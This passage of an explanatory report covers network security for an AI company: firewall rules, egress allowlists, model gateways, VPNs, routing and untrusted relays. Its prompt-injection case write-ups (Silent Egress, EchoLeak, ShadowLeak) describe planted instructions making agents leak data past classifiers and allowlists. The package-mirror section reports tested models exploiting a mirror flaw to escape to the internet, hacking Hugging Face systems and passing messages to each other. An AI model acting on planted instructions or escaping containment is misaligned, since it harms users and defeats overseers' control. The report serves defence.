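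A new rule may also fail to remove an intruder who is already connected. Google applies rule changes only to new connections, while in Kubernetes the effect on existing connections depends on the networking software. The NSA and its partners recommend being able to close all inbound connections to an AI system during a major incident. A company that plans to do this by changing a firewall rule should test whether open connections close.

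### What the default settings allow

Many machine-learning teams rent their networks or use Kubernetes, so the default settings matter, and several of them are open.

In Kubernetes, every pod can connect to every other pod and to outside addresses until someone writes a policy. The developers supply a short policy that blocks traffic to and from every pod in a namespace, a named section of the cluster. An administrator can apply this policy first and then add the permitted flows one at a time. The policy also blocks DNS, so DNS needs its own rule.

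Even a correct policy has no effect unless the cluster's network plugin, the software that connects the pods, supports policies. Kubernetes accepts the policy either way. According to an engineer's guide, *Kubernetes Network Policies*, the plugin Flannel does not support network policies, and k3s, a small version of Kubernetes, uses Flannel by default. The engineer has seen teams spend days debugging policies that their clusters did not enforce. The only reliable check is to try a forbidden connection and confirm that it fails.

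If an AWS customer doesn't choose a security group for a machine, AWS puts the machine in a default one. According to AWS's *Default security groups for your VPCs*, members of this group can connect to each other on all ports and to any outside address. The group blocks incoming traffic from the internet, but it doesn't prevent lateral movement between members or stop stolen data from leaving.

Google's default network lets machines connect to each other on all TCP ports, which covers most ordinary services. It also accepts connections from any internet address on ports 22 and 3389, which people use for remote login, though an attacker would still have to get past the login. Customers can delete these rules, and Google advises them to block all traffic by default and allow only what they need.

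Microsoft's Azure cloud used to give machines a hidden public address for outbound traffic if the customer hadn't set one up. According to aimeelittleton (2026), in *Private subnets by default in Azure Virtual Networks*, machines in newly created networks no longer get this address. Existing networks keep the old behaviour, and as of April 2026 the change did not yet apply to networks that customers set up with Terraform, an automation tool. Two training clusters in the same company can therefore have different rules for outbound traffic depending on when and how someone created them.

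A managed notebook is a web page in which a researcher writes and runs code on a machine rented from a cloud provider, with the software already installed. AWS's *Connect to Amazon SageMaker AI resources from within a VPC* states that SageMaker notebooks have direct internet access by default, so that users can download popular packages. AWS warns that this could allow malicious code in a public notebook or library to access the user's data.

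A company can turn this access off by attaching the notebook to its own private network. According to AWS's *Connect a Notebook Instance in a VPC to External Resources*, the notebook then can't train or host models until the company provides another route. That route can be a private endpoint, which connects only to a particular AWS service, or a NAT gateway, which lets internal machines open connections to the internet. The endpoint is safer for sensitive data, because a NAT gateway on its own restores most of the access the company removed.

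AWS warns that if the private network's rules for incoming traffic are too loose, anyone with access to the network could open the notebooks without logging in. Ray and PyTorch have the same weakness, since being on the network counts as permission.

Google's notebooks get public addresses by default, according to *GCP Vertex AI instances are not private misconfiguration detected in code*, a rule from Palo Alto Networks, which sells tools for finding such settings. Google Cloud's *Create a secure Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Workbench instance in a VPC* describes a more secure setup, in which the notebook has no external address and reaches the internet through a NAT gateway. Outsiders can't connect to the notebook, but code running in it can still send data out unless the company using it adds egress rules.

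### Development, test and production

Companies usually keep three copies of a software system apart. Programmers change the development copy freely, testers check the next version on the test copy, and customers use the production copy. ISO/IEC 27002 covers this separation in control 8.31. It is meant to stop experiments from breaking the live service and to stop attackers from entering through the development copy, which tends to have unfinished code and users with wide privileges. AWS notebook users, for example, have full administrative control of their machine.

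In conventional software, developers can often work with invented data, and most of the valuable information is in production. Machine learning partly reverses this because training is a development activity, yet the example company's training uses real customer records and produces the model's weights. If the company labelled its whole training cluster "development" and gave it looser rules, it would put its most valuable assets in its least protected environment.

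It makes sense to divide the network by the data and systems that each kind of work uses. Researchers try out ideas in an experimental zone with small models and public or artificial data, where they can install what they like. The main training zone holds the customer records and accepts only code that a colleague has reviewed. A test zone runs each candidate model without real customers. After testing, the company releases the model to the inference servers. The only route from the experimental zone to any other zone is through the review process.

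Models from outside need a separate inspection zone. Many companies download a trained model and adapt it, and some model files can contain code that runs when a program loads them. The NSA and its partners recommend inspecting an imported model in a secure development zone before running it in the company's main environment, with a scanner for malicious code if the organisation has approved one. This zone should have no route to the data store or the weight store, because it is used to open files that may be malicious.

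Separating the zones can leave machines idle. If the company reserves 16 of its 128 machines for experiments, the main training job loses 128 of its 1,024 processors, or 12.5%, even when nobody is experimenting. The company could move machines between the zones as demand changes, but it would have to erase them and update their rules each time. A leftover rule could give the experimental zone a path to the customer records.

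## What can a gateway see and stop?

A gateway can act only on what it can read. The simplest gateways read the addresses and ports on each piece of traffic. Others read the names of websites, whole web requests or the text of a conversation with a model. A gateway that reads more can stop more kinds of attack, but it also adds delay, makes more mistakes and exposes more private information to whoever runs it.

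### Filters that read addresses

Computers send data in packets, small blocks that each carry a source address, a destination address and usually two port numbers. A packet filter, the simplest kind of firewall, typically applies the first rule that matches a packet's addresses and ports. NIST (2009) notes that packet filters do not analyse the content of packets and that most operating systems and routers can filter packets this way.

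The example company's internal firewall could protect the training cluster with six rules:

| Rule | Source | Destination | Port | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training cluster, 10.2.0.0/16 | Package mirror, 10.8.0.20 | 443 | Allow |
| 2 | Training cluster | Data store, 10.1.0.10 | 5432 | Allow |
| 3 | Training cluster | Weight store, 10.3.0.5 | 443 | Allow |
| 4 | Laptops, 10.6.0.0/24 | Job server, 10.2.0.10 | 443 | Allow |
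| 5 | Administrators, 10.9.0.0/24 | Training cluster | 22 | Allow |
| 6 | Anything | Anything | Any | Refuse and record |

Suppose the training machine 10.2.0.37 needs a software package. It opens a connection from temporary port 51514 to port 443 on 10.8.0.20. The source, destination and port all match rule 1, so the firewall forwards the packet.

Later, a malicious program on the same machine tries to send a checkpoint to 198.51.100.7, an address on the internet, also on port 443. Rules 1 to 3 match the source but not the destination, and rules 4 and 5 don't match the source. The firewall therefore applies rule 6, which refuses the connection and records it. The company can see from the record that something is wrong with 10.2.0.37.

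The mirror's reply to the permitted request goes from 10.8.0.20 to port 51514 on the training machine, and none of the first five rules allows it. With a simple packet filter, the company would need another rule that lets the mirror send traffic to all 16,384 temporary ports on every machine in the cluster. An attacker who controlled the mirror could use the same rule to reach any program listening on those ports.

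A stateful firewall doesn't need the extra rule, because it lets replies through. NIST explains that this kind of firewall blocks packets that deviate from the expected state of a connection. The mirror can then reach only port 51514 on 10.2.0.37, and only until that connection ends.

Both kinds of filter usually add less than a millisecond of delay, and they reveal little about people beyond who connected to what. A stateful firewall uses some memory for every open connection, so a flood of new connections can overwhelm it.

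Neither kind can evaluate the contents of a permitted connection, so Rule 3 allows a sabotaged checkpoint as readily as a good one. An IP address is also weak evidence of who sent a request. OpenAI's *IP egress ranges*, a guide for companies that receive requests from OpenAI's products, warns that an address on its list identifies a network OpenAI operates, not a specific user, so it does not replace authentication.

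### Filters that read requests

A **proxy** ends a connection and opens a new one on the sender's behalf. To fetch a page from docs.example.org, the company's AI agent sends the site's name to the web proxy at 10.5.0.20. The proxy checks the name against its list, connects to the site and passes the encrypted data back and forth. It can see the name, the time and the amount of data, but not which page the agent read or what it sent.

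Filtering web traffic by domain name works better than filtering by IP address, because large hosting companies serve thousands of sites from the same addresses and often change them. But a rule based on a name can still be too broad, since allowing a code-hosting site allows every account on it, including an attacker's. The proxy's extra connection usually adds a few milliseconds, and if the proxy fails, everything behind it loses access to the web.

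A **web application firewall** sits in front of a web service and reads whole requests after decryption. It can block requests that are too large, call functions that are not on an approved list, or resemble known attacks, such as a database command typed into a name field. At the company's public interface, it could block any request for more than 64 answers.

A web application firewall may block legitimate questions to a language model, because a customer who wants help with a database command may send text that matches the firewall's attack patterns. The company would probably have to relax those patterns for the field that holds the question. The firewall also misses attacks that look like ordinary use, and it lets its operators read every customer's questions.

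A **TLS-inspecting gateway** reads encrypted traffic that leaves the company. To set it up, the company creates its own certificate authority and configures its machines to trust it. When a laptop connects to an outside website, the gateway makes its own encrypted connection to the site and checks the site's certificate. It then gives the laptop a substitute certificate signed by the company's authority. The gateway decrypts what arrives on one connection, inspects it and encrypts it again for the other.

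Decrypting traffic lets the gateway search outgoing data for customer records or incoming files for malware. It won't recognise records that someone encrypted before sending them. Some programs accept only a site's original certificate, so companies usually have to exempt them from inspection. Decrypting and re-encrypting traffic also takes time and computing power.

The loss of privacy is a bigger drawback. The gateway could read employees' messages to their bank or doctor, which is why many companies exempt those sites from inspection. An intruder who took over the gateway could read everything too. If the gateway didn't check outside certificates properly, every machine behind it would be less safe than without inspection. Inspection is easier to justify for a training cluster, where nobody does private browsing. But a cluster should be allowed to reach so few destinations that there is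 little traffic to inspect.

### Refusing outgoing traffic by default

An egress allowlist makes it harder for attackers to send stolen data out and to control the machines they have taken over.

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) is an early public account of this approach at a leading AI company. In June 2024, OpenAI's research clusters ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud and used Kubernetes to manage the work. Network policies blocked outgoing traffic by default, and programs could contact only the external destinations that staff had listed. Private links to cloud services kept the list short. Several people had to approve access to storage that held sensitive model weights. OpenAI also hired an outside firm to try to break in, but the account doesn't include the results. The company has since redesigned these controls.

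**Private links**, such as AWS's private endpoints, connect a customer's network directly to a cloud service. If the example company kept checkpoints in rented cloud storage, a private link would let its cluster save them without a route to the internet. Some private links lead only to one customer's storage, while others lead to a service that all of the provider's customers share. With a shared service, the company also needs a rule that allows access only to its own storage accounts. Otherwise, a thief could copy the weights to another account on the same service.

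**DNS filtering** controls which names a machine can look up. The company's flow table still has no row for DNS, so the company adds its own DNS server and blocks queries to any other. This server answers the training cluster's queries only for internal names, such as those of the mirror and the weight store. The cluster and the agent don't need to look up outside names, because the web proxy does that for any machine allowed to use it.

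DNS filtering doesn't stop a program that already has a numerical address, so the firewall still has to block that connection. A lookup can also carry data out, because a DNS server that has no record of a name forwards the lookup to the server responsible for that name, which an attacker may control. At 200 bytes per lookup, stealing the 140-gigabyte model would take 700 million lookups, but stealing a password could take only one. A DNS server that refuses unlisted names closes this route. Its log of lookups is useful for finding infected machines, though on a laptop it also amounts to a record of what an employee reads.

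A **package mirror** lets other machines install software without connecting to the internet. But the mirror needs an internet connection, and every machine that installs software can reach it, so a flaw in the mirror can let those machines bypass the egress rules.

This happened to OpenAI in July 2026, while the company was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The test environment allowed network access only to an internal package mirror. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models found a previously unknown flaw in the mirror's software, reached the internet and then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the network controls did block a direct attempt to reach the internet.

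Even without a flaw, the mirror allowed more than OpenAI intended. All the agents shared a password that let them read and write files, and they used the mirror to leave each other messages. The example company could prevent this by making its mirror read-only for the machines that install software. It should also assume that the mirror will have flaws, and limit what the mirror can reach. GitLab (2026) recommended something similar after the incident. As models get better at finding and combining flaws, a long allowlist gives an agent more systems to search for them.

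### Gateways that understand model requests

LiteLLM, an open-source model gateway, provides one interface to more than 100 model providers. *Off Guard*, a Wiz report (Shriki, 2026), estimates that about a third of cloud environments contain it.

In the example company, the model gateway at 10.8.0.10 first checks the caller's key. Each customer and each internal program should have its own key, so the company can cancel one without cutting off the others. The gateway then checks the caller's quota. A limit of 60 questions a minute allows one account 86,400 a day, so someone with ten accounts could ask 864,000. Quotas slow an attacker who studies the model through thousands of questions, but only if it is hard to open many accounts.

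The gateway also logs requests, which helps the company investigate misuse but creates another store of sensitive text. In March 2026, LiteLLM reported that its logs could include callers' keys in plain text when a company had written its own screening check in a certain way. Anyone with access to the logs could have read those keys.

Finally, the gateway can screen questions and answers. Simple checks look for fixed patterns, such as credit card numbers. More flexible checks use a classifier, often another language model, to detect requests for help with a weapon or answers that reveal a secret.

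These judgements are much less certain than matching an address against a list, which a person can check for mistakes. An attacker can keep rephrasing a forbidden request until one version gets through.

A gateway can also raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of harmful questions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If 100 of the company's 1,000,000 daily questions are harmful, the classifier catches 95 of them but also flags 9,999 harmless questions, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged questions is harmful. Blocking all the flagged questions would annoy thousands of customers a day, and having people review them would require a large staff.

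*The Framing Gap* (2026), a study of attacks that make AI agents leak data, compares defences by what each one has to recognise. A filter that reads outgoing text has to recognise the secret, so an attacker can evade it by getting the model to encode the secret in a form the filter can't detect. An allowlist of destinations works without reading the message. *The Framing Gap* concludes that checks on where data is going or where it came from are the robust ones, but acknowledges that they make an agent less useful when its task requires open access to many destinations.

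Screening also causes delay, because the gateway has to hold text back to check it before the customer sees it. If the model writes 50 words a second and the gateway checks 100 at a time, the customer waits two extra seconds for the first words. Classifiers also need computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring the company's research models takes roughly 20% as much computing as running them, though that system also examines the models' internal activity.

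The operator must also decide what happens when a check breaks down. LiteLLM's release notes *v1.83.3-stable* describe an optional setting that logs the failure and lets the request continue. This keeps the service running and may be reasonable for a check on tone, but the gateway should refuse the request if the check was meant to stop customer records from leaving.

### Leaks through permitted destinations

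An attacker can hide instructions in a web page (prompt injection) and use an AI agent's internet access to steal data. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a paper on healthcare agents, notes that an agent without egress controls can send any data to any destination by web request, email or messaging service. A planted instruction to send database query results to an outside address would succeed unnoticed.

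In *Silent Egress* (2026), an agent read web pages containing planted instructions and sent data to a simulated attacker's server in about 88% of 480 trials. It never did so in 120 trials with harmless pages. The agent ran on Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model that was already old at the time, so the attack may succeed less often against stronger models. The agent had no legitimate reason to contact the attacker's server, so an allowlist would have blocked the connection, and the refused connection would have been a good warning sign.

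The allowlist doesn't help when data can leave through a destination on the list, as in EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot is an AI assistant that can read its users' emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how researchers at Aim Security showed that an attacker could steal internal information by sending an employee one email. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, instructions in the email could make Copilot include sensitive information in its answer in a way that caused the employee's software to send the information out, without the employee clicking on anything.

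Microsoft had several defences, including a classifier for planted instructions and an allowlist that blocked connections to unknown sites. The classifier missed the instructions because the email containing them read like ordinary business text. The allowlist failed because one of the Microsoft services on it could pass requests on to other sites.

Aim Security reported the flaw privately in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the public announcement in June, and customers did not have to do anything. Microsoft found no evidence that attackers had used it. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

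The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a related attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden instructions in an email made the agent find sensitive information in the inbox and send it to an outside site. The researchers reported that the attack worked in all of their repeated tests. The traffic left from OpenAI's servers and never crossed the customer's network, so a firewall there could not block or record it. The example company runs its agent on its own machines, where the web proxy handles every request. If it rented a hosted agent instead, it would depend on the provider's egress rules.

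More detailed rules can reduce the leak. NVIDIA's *What is the best way to control which external APIs* (2026) describes OpenShell, the company's software for confining agents. OpenShell blocks all outgoing connections except listed ones, and a rule can specify the destination, the kind of request, the part of the site and the program allowed to connect. The example company could let its agent read pages on a documentation site but not submit anything. Some risk would remain, because even a request to read a page includes a little text that the agent chose.

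*Environment Steering* (2026) treats a destination allowlist as a sufficient defence when the user's instructions name the destination. If a customer asks the agent to email a report to a colleague, the gateway can permit that recipient and refuse all others, whatever the agent reads in the meantime. This is a strong rule for emails and payments, but it fails if the permitted destination passes data on to someone else, as happened with Microsoft's list.

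Research tasks are harder, because the user usually can't name every useful site in advance. The company can instead limit the data the agent can access. The company's flow table doesn't allow connections from the agent to the data store, so a planted instruction can't make the agent fetch other customers' records from there. The agent can still leak the question it is working on and any documents the customer attached.

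### The gateway as a target

An attacker who takes over a model gateway such as LiteLLM can gain a lot of access at once. Shriki explains that LiteLLM can hold keys for every model provider a company uses, handles every question and answer, and may connect to internal tools. In 2026, attackers and researchers found several ways into LiteLLM or the machines that ran it.

Wiz scanned 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the internet and found that 9.6%, or about 295, accepted the default master key or required no key. It also found flaws that could let an attacker get past a login or take over the machine. LiteLLM has since fixed them, but CISA has confirmed that attackers were exploiting one, and Wiz saw attacks on its decoy servers.

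In April 2026, LiteLLM disclosed a flaw in how its gateway checked keys. Anyone who could reach the gateway could exploit the flaw without logging in. Attackers did so within 36 hours of the disclosure, which left little time to install the fix (SC Media, *LiteLLM exploited within 36 hours of disclosure via SQL injection bug*). SecurityWeek's *Fresh LiteLLM Vulnerability Exploited Shortly After Disclosure* reports that they accessed database tables with sensitive information. A firewall that admitted only known machines would have kept most of the attackers from reaching the gateway.

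Attackers also tampered with the software itself. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), two malicious versions appeared on PyPI, the main public source of Python packages, on March 24. Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, reports that malicious releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations. This figure is an estimate of exposure, not confirmed thefts.

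LiteLLM was attacked again on October 21, despite the security improvements it had made after March. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a key that a LiteLLM employee accidentally published in May. The company noticed the mistake but never cancelled the key, which gave access to an experimental system. That system held a token with full control over all of LiteLLM's code. Releases normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in the office, but LiteLLM had relaxed that rule a few days earlier so that it could publish more often. Jensen and Wang concede that the attacker could have removed the rule anyway.

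The October version stole credentials and installed tools for remote control. It was available on PyPI for an hour and 43 minutes and as a container image for two hours and 40 minutes. LiteLLM's own release system had built and signed it, so a signature check might well have accepted it.

A package mirror that held every new release for a day before offering it to other machines would have kept this version out. But a company that waited two weeks to install each update could have been without the April fix while attackers were already using the flaw. The example company could hold ordinary updates for several days and have someone review urgent security fixes immediately. LiteLLM now gives customers the fixes for its most severe flaws privately before publishing them, because attackers can use a published fix to work out how to exploit the flaw.

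A gateway can also fail and interrupt the service without any attack. In April, LiteLLM gateways froze, typically for 30 to 120 seconds, when their database stopped responding, and Kubernetes then shut them down and restarted them. In September, one customer's gateways repeatedly ran out of memory over three days, and thousands of requests failed. Running several copies of a gateway protects against a broken machine, but it didn't prevent these failures because every copy had the same flaw.

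To limit the damage from a break-in, a company can give the gateway several keys with limited permissions and spending limits instead of one powerful key, replace them regularly, and cancel any that may have leaked. It can also restrict which addresses can use the keys. OpenAI's *IP allowlist* describes a setting that rejects requests from unlisted addresses, even with a valid key. A thief could then use a stolen key only through one of the company's own addresses, for example by sending requests from the hijacked gateway.

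The gateway also needs its own egress rules. The example company's flow table lets the model gateway connect to the inference servers, the agent and the data store, but not to the internet, so malware on the gateway would have no direct way to send keys out. But the gateway shares a subnet with the package mirror, which can use the web proxy. Traffic between two machines on one subnet doesn't normally pass through the firewall between zones, so the company should add a rule on each machine that blocks connections from the other.

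## What do VPNs and secure routing protect?

A VPN (virtual private network) is an encrypted tunnel that joins machines or sites over an untrusted network. It keeps outsiders from reading or changing the traffic in transit, but it doesn't help against an attacker who controls one end. Secure routing is meant to make sure that traffic goes to the right network.

### How a tunnel works

Suppose a researcher at the example company works from home. The company adds a VPN gateway at 203.0.113.20 and installs WireGuard, a widely used open-source VPN program, on the gateway and the laptop. Each machine generates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it can share. An administrator enters the laptop's public key on the gateway and pairs it with the internal address 10.6.0.50.

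When the researcher connects, the laptop and the gateway first prove to each other that each holds the private key matching its listed public key. The gateway doesn't reply to a stranger's machine, so it is hard to find by scanning the internet.

The two machines then agree on a secret key without ever sending it. A toy version of the method uses two public numbers, 23 and 5. The laptop picks a secret number, 6, and sends the remainder of 5⁶ divided by 23, which is 8. The gateway picks 15 and sends the remainder of 5¹⁵ divided by 23, which is 19. Each raises the number it received to the power of its own secret and takes the remainder again:

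19⁶ mod 23 = 8¹⁵ mod 23 = 2

Both now have the number 2, while an eavesdropper has seen only 23, 5, 8 and 19. Anyone could find secrets this small by trying every possibility, so WireGuard uses a related calculation with 256-bit numbers. It makes a new key about every two minutes and discards the old one, so someone who steals the laptop next month can't decrypt traffic recorded today.

Finally, the laptop encrypts each whole packet, including its addresses, and puts it inside a new packet. A packet from 10.6.0.50 to the job server at 10.2.0.10 travels inside one from the researcher's home address to 203.0.113.20. The gateway decrypts the inner packet, checks that its source address belongs to that laptop's key, and passes it to the company's firewall.

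IPsec, an older standard that most business routers support, also encrypts whole packets. TLS protects only the contents of a single connection.

| | What it encrypts | How the ends identify each other | Where protection ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPsec, in tunnel mode | Whole packets, including inside addresses | Certificates or a shared secret | Usually at a gateway or router at each site |
| WireGuard | Whole packets, including inside addresses | A list of public keys | At the machine or gateway that runs it |
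| TLS | The contents of one connection, but not its addresses and ports | A certificate for the server, and optionally one for the client | At the program, or at a proxy in front of it |

IPsec lets the two sides negotiate their encryption algorithms, which helps equipment from different makers work together but also lets administrators choose weak settings. WireGuard has one fixed set of algorithms, so administrators have less to misconfigure, but everyone would have to update if one of the algorithms proved insecure. Some VPN products carry whole packets inside a TLS connection, which gets through networks that allow only web traffic.

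### A laptop at home and a second data centre

With the tunnel in place, the researcher's internet provider can't see which internal machines the laptop contacts. But the VPN gateway identifies only the laptop, not the software using the tunnel, so malware on the laptop can use it too.

If malware infects a researcher's laptop, the rules behind the VPN gateway determine what it can reach. On a flat network, the laptop could try to connect to any of the company's 67,584 inside addresses. Under the company's flow table, it can reach only the job server and the web proxy, but that is still enough to submit a malicious training job. Requiring a code from a separate device helps when someone steals a password, but not when the malware waits for the researcher to log in.

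Suppose the company opens a second data centre with more inference servers, at 10.20.0.0/16. A gateway at each site sets up an IPsec tunnel to the other. When a server at the new site requests the 140-gigabyte model from the weight store, the transfer takes at least 112 seconds over a 10-gigabit-per-second link. The tunnel adds roughly 60 bytes to each 1,500-byte packet, which lengthens the transfer by about five seconds if the gateways can encrypt fast enough.

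This tunnel ends at the gateways, so the weights travel unencrypted inside each building unless the server and the weight store also use TLS. The company should use both the tunnel and TLS. It also needs to enforce the flow table at both sites, or an attacker who breaks into the new site could use the tunnel to reach the rest of the company.

### Attacks on VPN devices

A VPN gateway is an attractive target because it accepts traffic from the whole internet, often stores passwords and keys, and has a route into the internal network. It is one kind of edge device, along with the firewalls and routers at a network's boundary.

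Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches from incidents between October 2024 and November 2025. The most common known way in was exploiting software flaws, at 31% of cases, compared with 13% for misused credentials. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of actively exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

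VPNs, firewalls, routers and switches played a part in 5% of breaches, up from 1.5%, according to Eclypsium (2026), which sells security tools for such devices. Some of the increase comes from a change in how Verizon classifies remote access in its breach report. In the report's previous edition, edge devices and VPNs made up 22% of the targets in attacks on software flaws, up from 3%, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The 5% and 22% figures have different bases, so they don't show a decline.

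CISA has issued US federal agencies a series of emergency orders about edge devices. In September 2025 it ordered them to check Cisco devices for signs of a break-in. CISA (2025) warned that the attackers' access could survive restarts and system upgrades, so an agency that only installed the update might have left an intruder in place. In October CISA issued an order about F5 devices, which direct traffic to applications and can also serve as VPN gateways. FedRAMP (2025) warned that attackers could take stored credentials from these devices and move on to other machines.

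On February 25, 2026, CISA issued an order about Cisco's SD-WAN, which manages the links between an organisation's sites. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Issues Emergency Directive Over Exploited Cisco SD-WAN Flaws* reports that attackers were already using a flaw rated 10 out of 10 for severity, which could give them administrative control without a login. Agencies had until the following night to list their systems and until 5 p.m. on February 27 to install the updates, according to MeriTalk (2026). An organisation that took 43 days to install them, the median Verizon reported, would have finished in April.

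CISA also ordered agencies that month to remove edge devices that no longer receive security updates. According to *CISA Orders Federal Agencies to Replace End-of-Life Edge Devices Within 18 Months*, these include routers, firewalls and VPN concentrators, which handle many tunnels at once.

The example company can limit the damage from a compromised VPN gateway by putting the gateway in its own public access zone, with the internal firewall behind it, and keeping the gateway's logs on another machine. An attacker who controls the gateway can pose as any researcher who uses it, so administrators should have a way to connect that bypasses it.

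### Access to one application at a time

Many security engineers want to replace network-wide tunnels with per-application access, which is the remote-access part of zero trust. A zero-trust system authenticates and authorises every request, whatever network it comes from. The researcher connects to an access proxy, which checks the person, the laptop and the requested application, then opens its own connection to the job server. The laptop never gets an address on the internal network, so malware on it can't scan that network for other machines.

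The immediate gain for this company is modest because its flow table already limits laptops to two machines. A company with a flat network would gain much more. The proxy can also check each request, so it can cut off a researcher in the middle of the day if their account starts behaving strangely. But it can't distinguish a training job submitted by the researcher from one submitted by the malware. The proxy is also exposed to the internet, as the VPN gateway was, and needs the same urgent updates. Older programs that don't work through a proxy may still need a tunnel.

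### What encrypted traffic reveals

Someone watching the link between the two data centres can see the gateways' addresses, when data is sent and how much. A burst of 140 gigabytes probably means the company has moved a model. TLS alone reveals more, because it leaves the addresses of the two communicating machines visible.

The sizes and timing of messages can also reveal a conversation's topic, as McDonald and Bar Or showed in Whisper Leak. They trained classifiers on 80 of the 100 versions of the money-laundering question and tested them on the other 20. Guessing would score about 50% on their measure. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models, and 71.2% even for the most resistant model, Amazon's Nova Lite. Sizes usually revealed more than timing. On Mistral Large, one type of classifier scored 100.0% from sizes alone and 64.3% from timing alone.

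McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI responded with fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to act or never answered. OpenAI and Microsoft now add a string of random length to each piece of an answer, as Cloudflare had done after an earlier study.

On one of Microsoft's models, this padding lowered the score only from 97.5% to 92.9%. One likely reason is that random padding averages out. If an answer has 400 pieces and each gets 0 to 20 extra bytes, an eavesdropper can subtract the expected 4,000 bytes and estimate the answer's length to within about 120 bytes. The timing also remains visible. Even so, McDonald and Bar Or judge that the padding probably makes the attack impractical with current techniques.

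Sending several words at once removed most of the risk for most models tested, but lowered the score for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini only from 98.2% to 94.8%. Adding fake packets had a similar effect on that model, and typically doubles or triples the traffic.

A customer in the café can use a VPN to hide from the café which service the app is contacting. The VPN may also blur packet sizes a little, since WireGuard rounds packets up to a multiple of 16 bytes. But anyone watching the traffic where it leaves the VPN sees the original TLS messages.

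### False routes

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, each with its own number. A network announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can deliver to, and they pass the announcement on. If two announcements cover the same address, routers choose the more specific one. BGP, the protocol that carries these announcements, was designed without a way to check whether they are true.

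Suppose the company's provider, network 64500, announces 203.0.112.0/20, a block of 4,096 addresses that includes the company's public interface and VPN gateway. Then network 64511, by mistake or on purpose, announces 203.0.113.0/24. Routers that accept this announcement send the company's traffic to network 64511, because they prefer the more specific /24 to the /20.

Network 64511 can discard the traffic, which takes the service offline for many customers, or record the size and timing of its packets. It can't easily pose as the company, because it has neither the company's certificate nor the VPN gateway's private key. In April 2018, attackers used false routes to Amazon's DNS servers to redirect a cryptocurrency site's visitors to a copy of the site. Browsers warned that the certificate was invalid, but some visitors clicked past the warning and lost money.

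RPKI, a system of signed records, lets networks check who may announce a block of IP addresses. The provider publishes a record authorizing only network 64500 to announce 203.0.112.0/20, and only as a /20. Other networks download these records and check each announcement against them, a process called origin validation.

| Announcement | Result |
|---|---|
| 203.0.112.0/20 from network 64500 | Valid |
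| 203.0.113.0/24 from network 64511 | Invalid, because of the wrong network and a block that is too specific |
| 203.0.112.0/20 from network 64511, which falsely lists 64500 as the origin | Valid |
| A block with no record | Unknown, and most networks accept it |

Origin validation catches the common mistakes and the simplest attacks. The announcement in the third row passes because the check covers only the network at the start of the path. A false announcement of this kind attracts less traffic, since it is no more specific than the real one and its path looks longer. The company can ask its provider to publish records, but it depends on other networks to check them and reject invalid routes, and it can't make distant networks do so.

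A private link to a cloud service avoids the problem, because the traffic stays on the provider's own network and doesn't depend on public announcements. A leased line between the two data centres has the same advantage. The line's operator could still read unencrypted traffic, so the company should encrypt it. Designs for SL5, the highest of RAND's five security levels for model weights, put dedicated encryption devices at both ends.

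### Relays that read model requests

Encryption does not protect users from a middleman they have chosen to trust. Many people reach commercial models through third-party relays, which act as gateways and forward requests to several model providers from one account. The user's TLS connection ends at the relay, so the relay can read and change everything, including the instructions a coding agent is about to follow.

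Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid and 400 free relays in *Your Agent Is Mine*. Nine (2.1%), one paid and eight free, inserted malicious code into answers. Seventeen used cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and one stole cryptocurrency from a planted account. The researchers also ran weakly protected decoys to see what passes through a careless relay. They saw 99 credentials across 440 coding sessions, and in 401 sessions the agent was already running autonomously.

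A later test was more reassuring. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, checked 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 and confirmed no insertions of malicious code in 3,332 answers. But these were mostly established-looking services with English websites and card payments, and the test requests contained no credentials to steal. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) also points out that a relay can be set to misbehave only when a chosen keyword or tool appears, so a limited audit may miss it.

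Wu and colleagues found that answers from seven of the ten cheaper relays differed measurably from the official model's, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. With so few relays, the gap could be due to chance. Differences in the answers don't prove that a relay substituted a cheaper model, because altered instructions or stored answers could have the same effect. Four relays returned requests to use tools even though tools were disabled, but none did when the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later.

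Five relays also reported 4,200 to 60,000 more input tokens (the pieces of text that providers bill for) than the official service did for the same request. At one of them, the researchers could confirm from the account balance that customers paid for the excess.

Two proposals would limit what a relay can do. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* describes a relay that runs in a protected part of a processor, so its operator can bill for requests but can't read or change them. The customer's software verifies this before it sends anything. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) proposes that the model provider sign the parts of an answer that tell an agent what to do, so the agent can detect changes. Signing the whole answer would cause false alarms, because honest relays often reformat it. Signatures don't stop the relay from reading the conversation, and they require the provider's cooperation.

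The example company can leave relays off its web proxy's allowlist, so researchers who use outside models would have to connect to the official providers.

### Training over the internet

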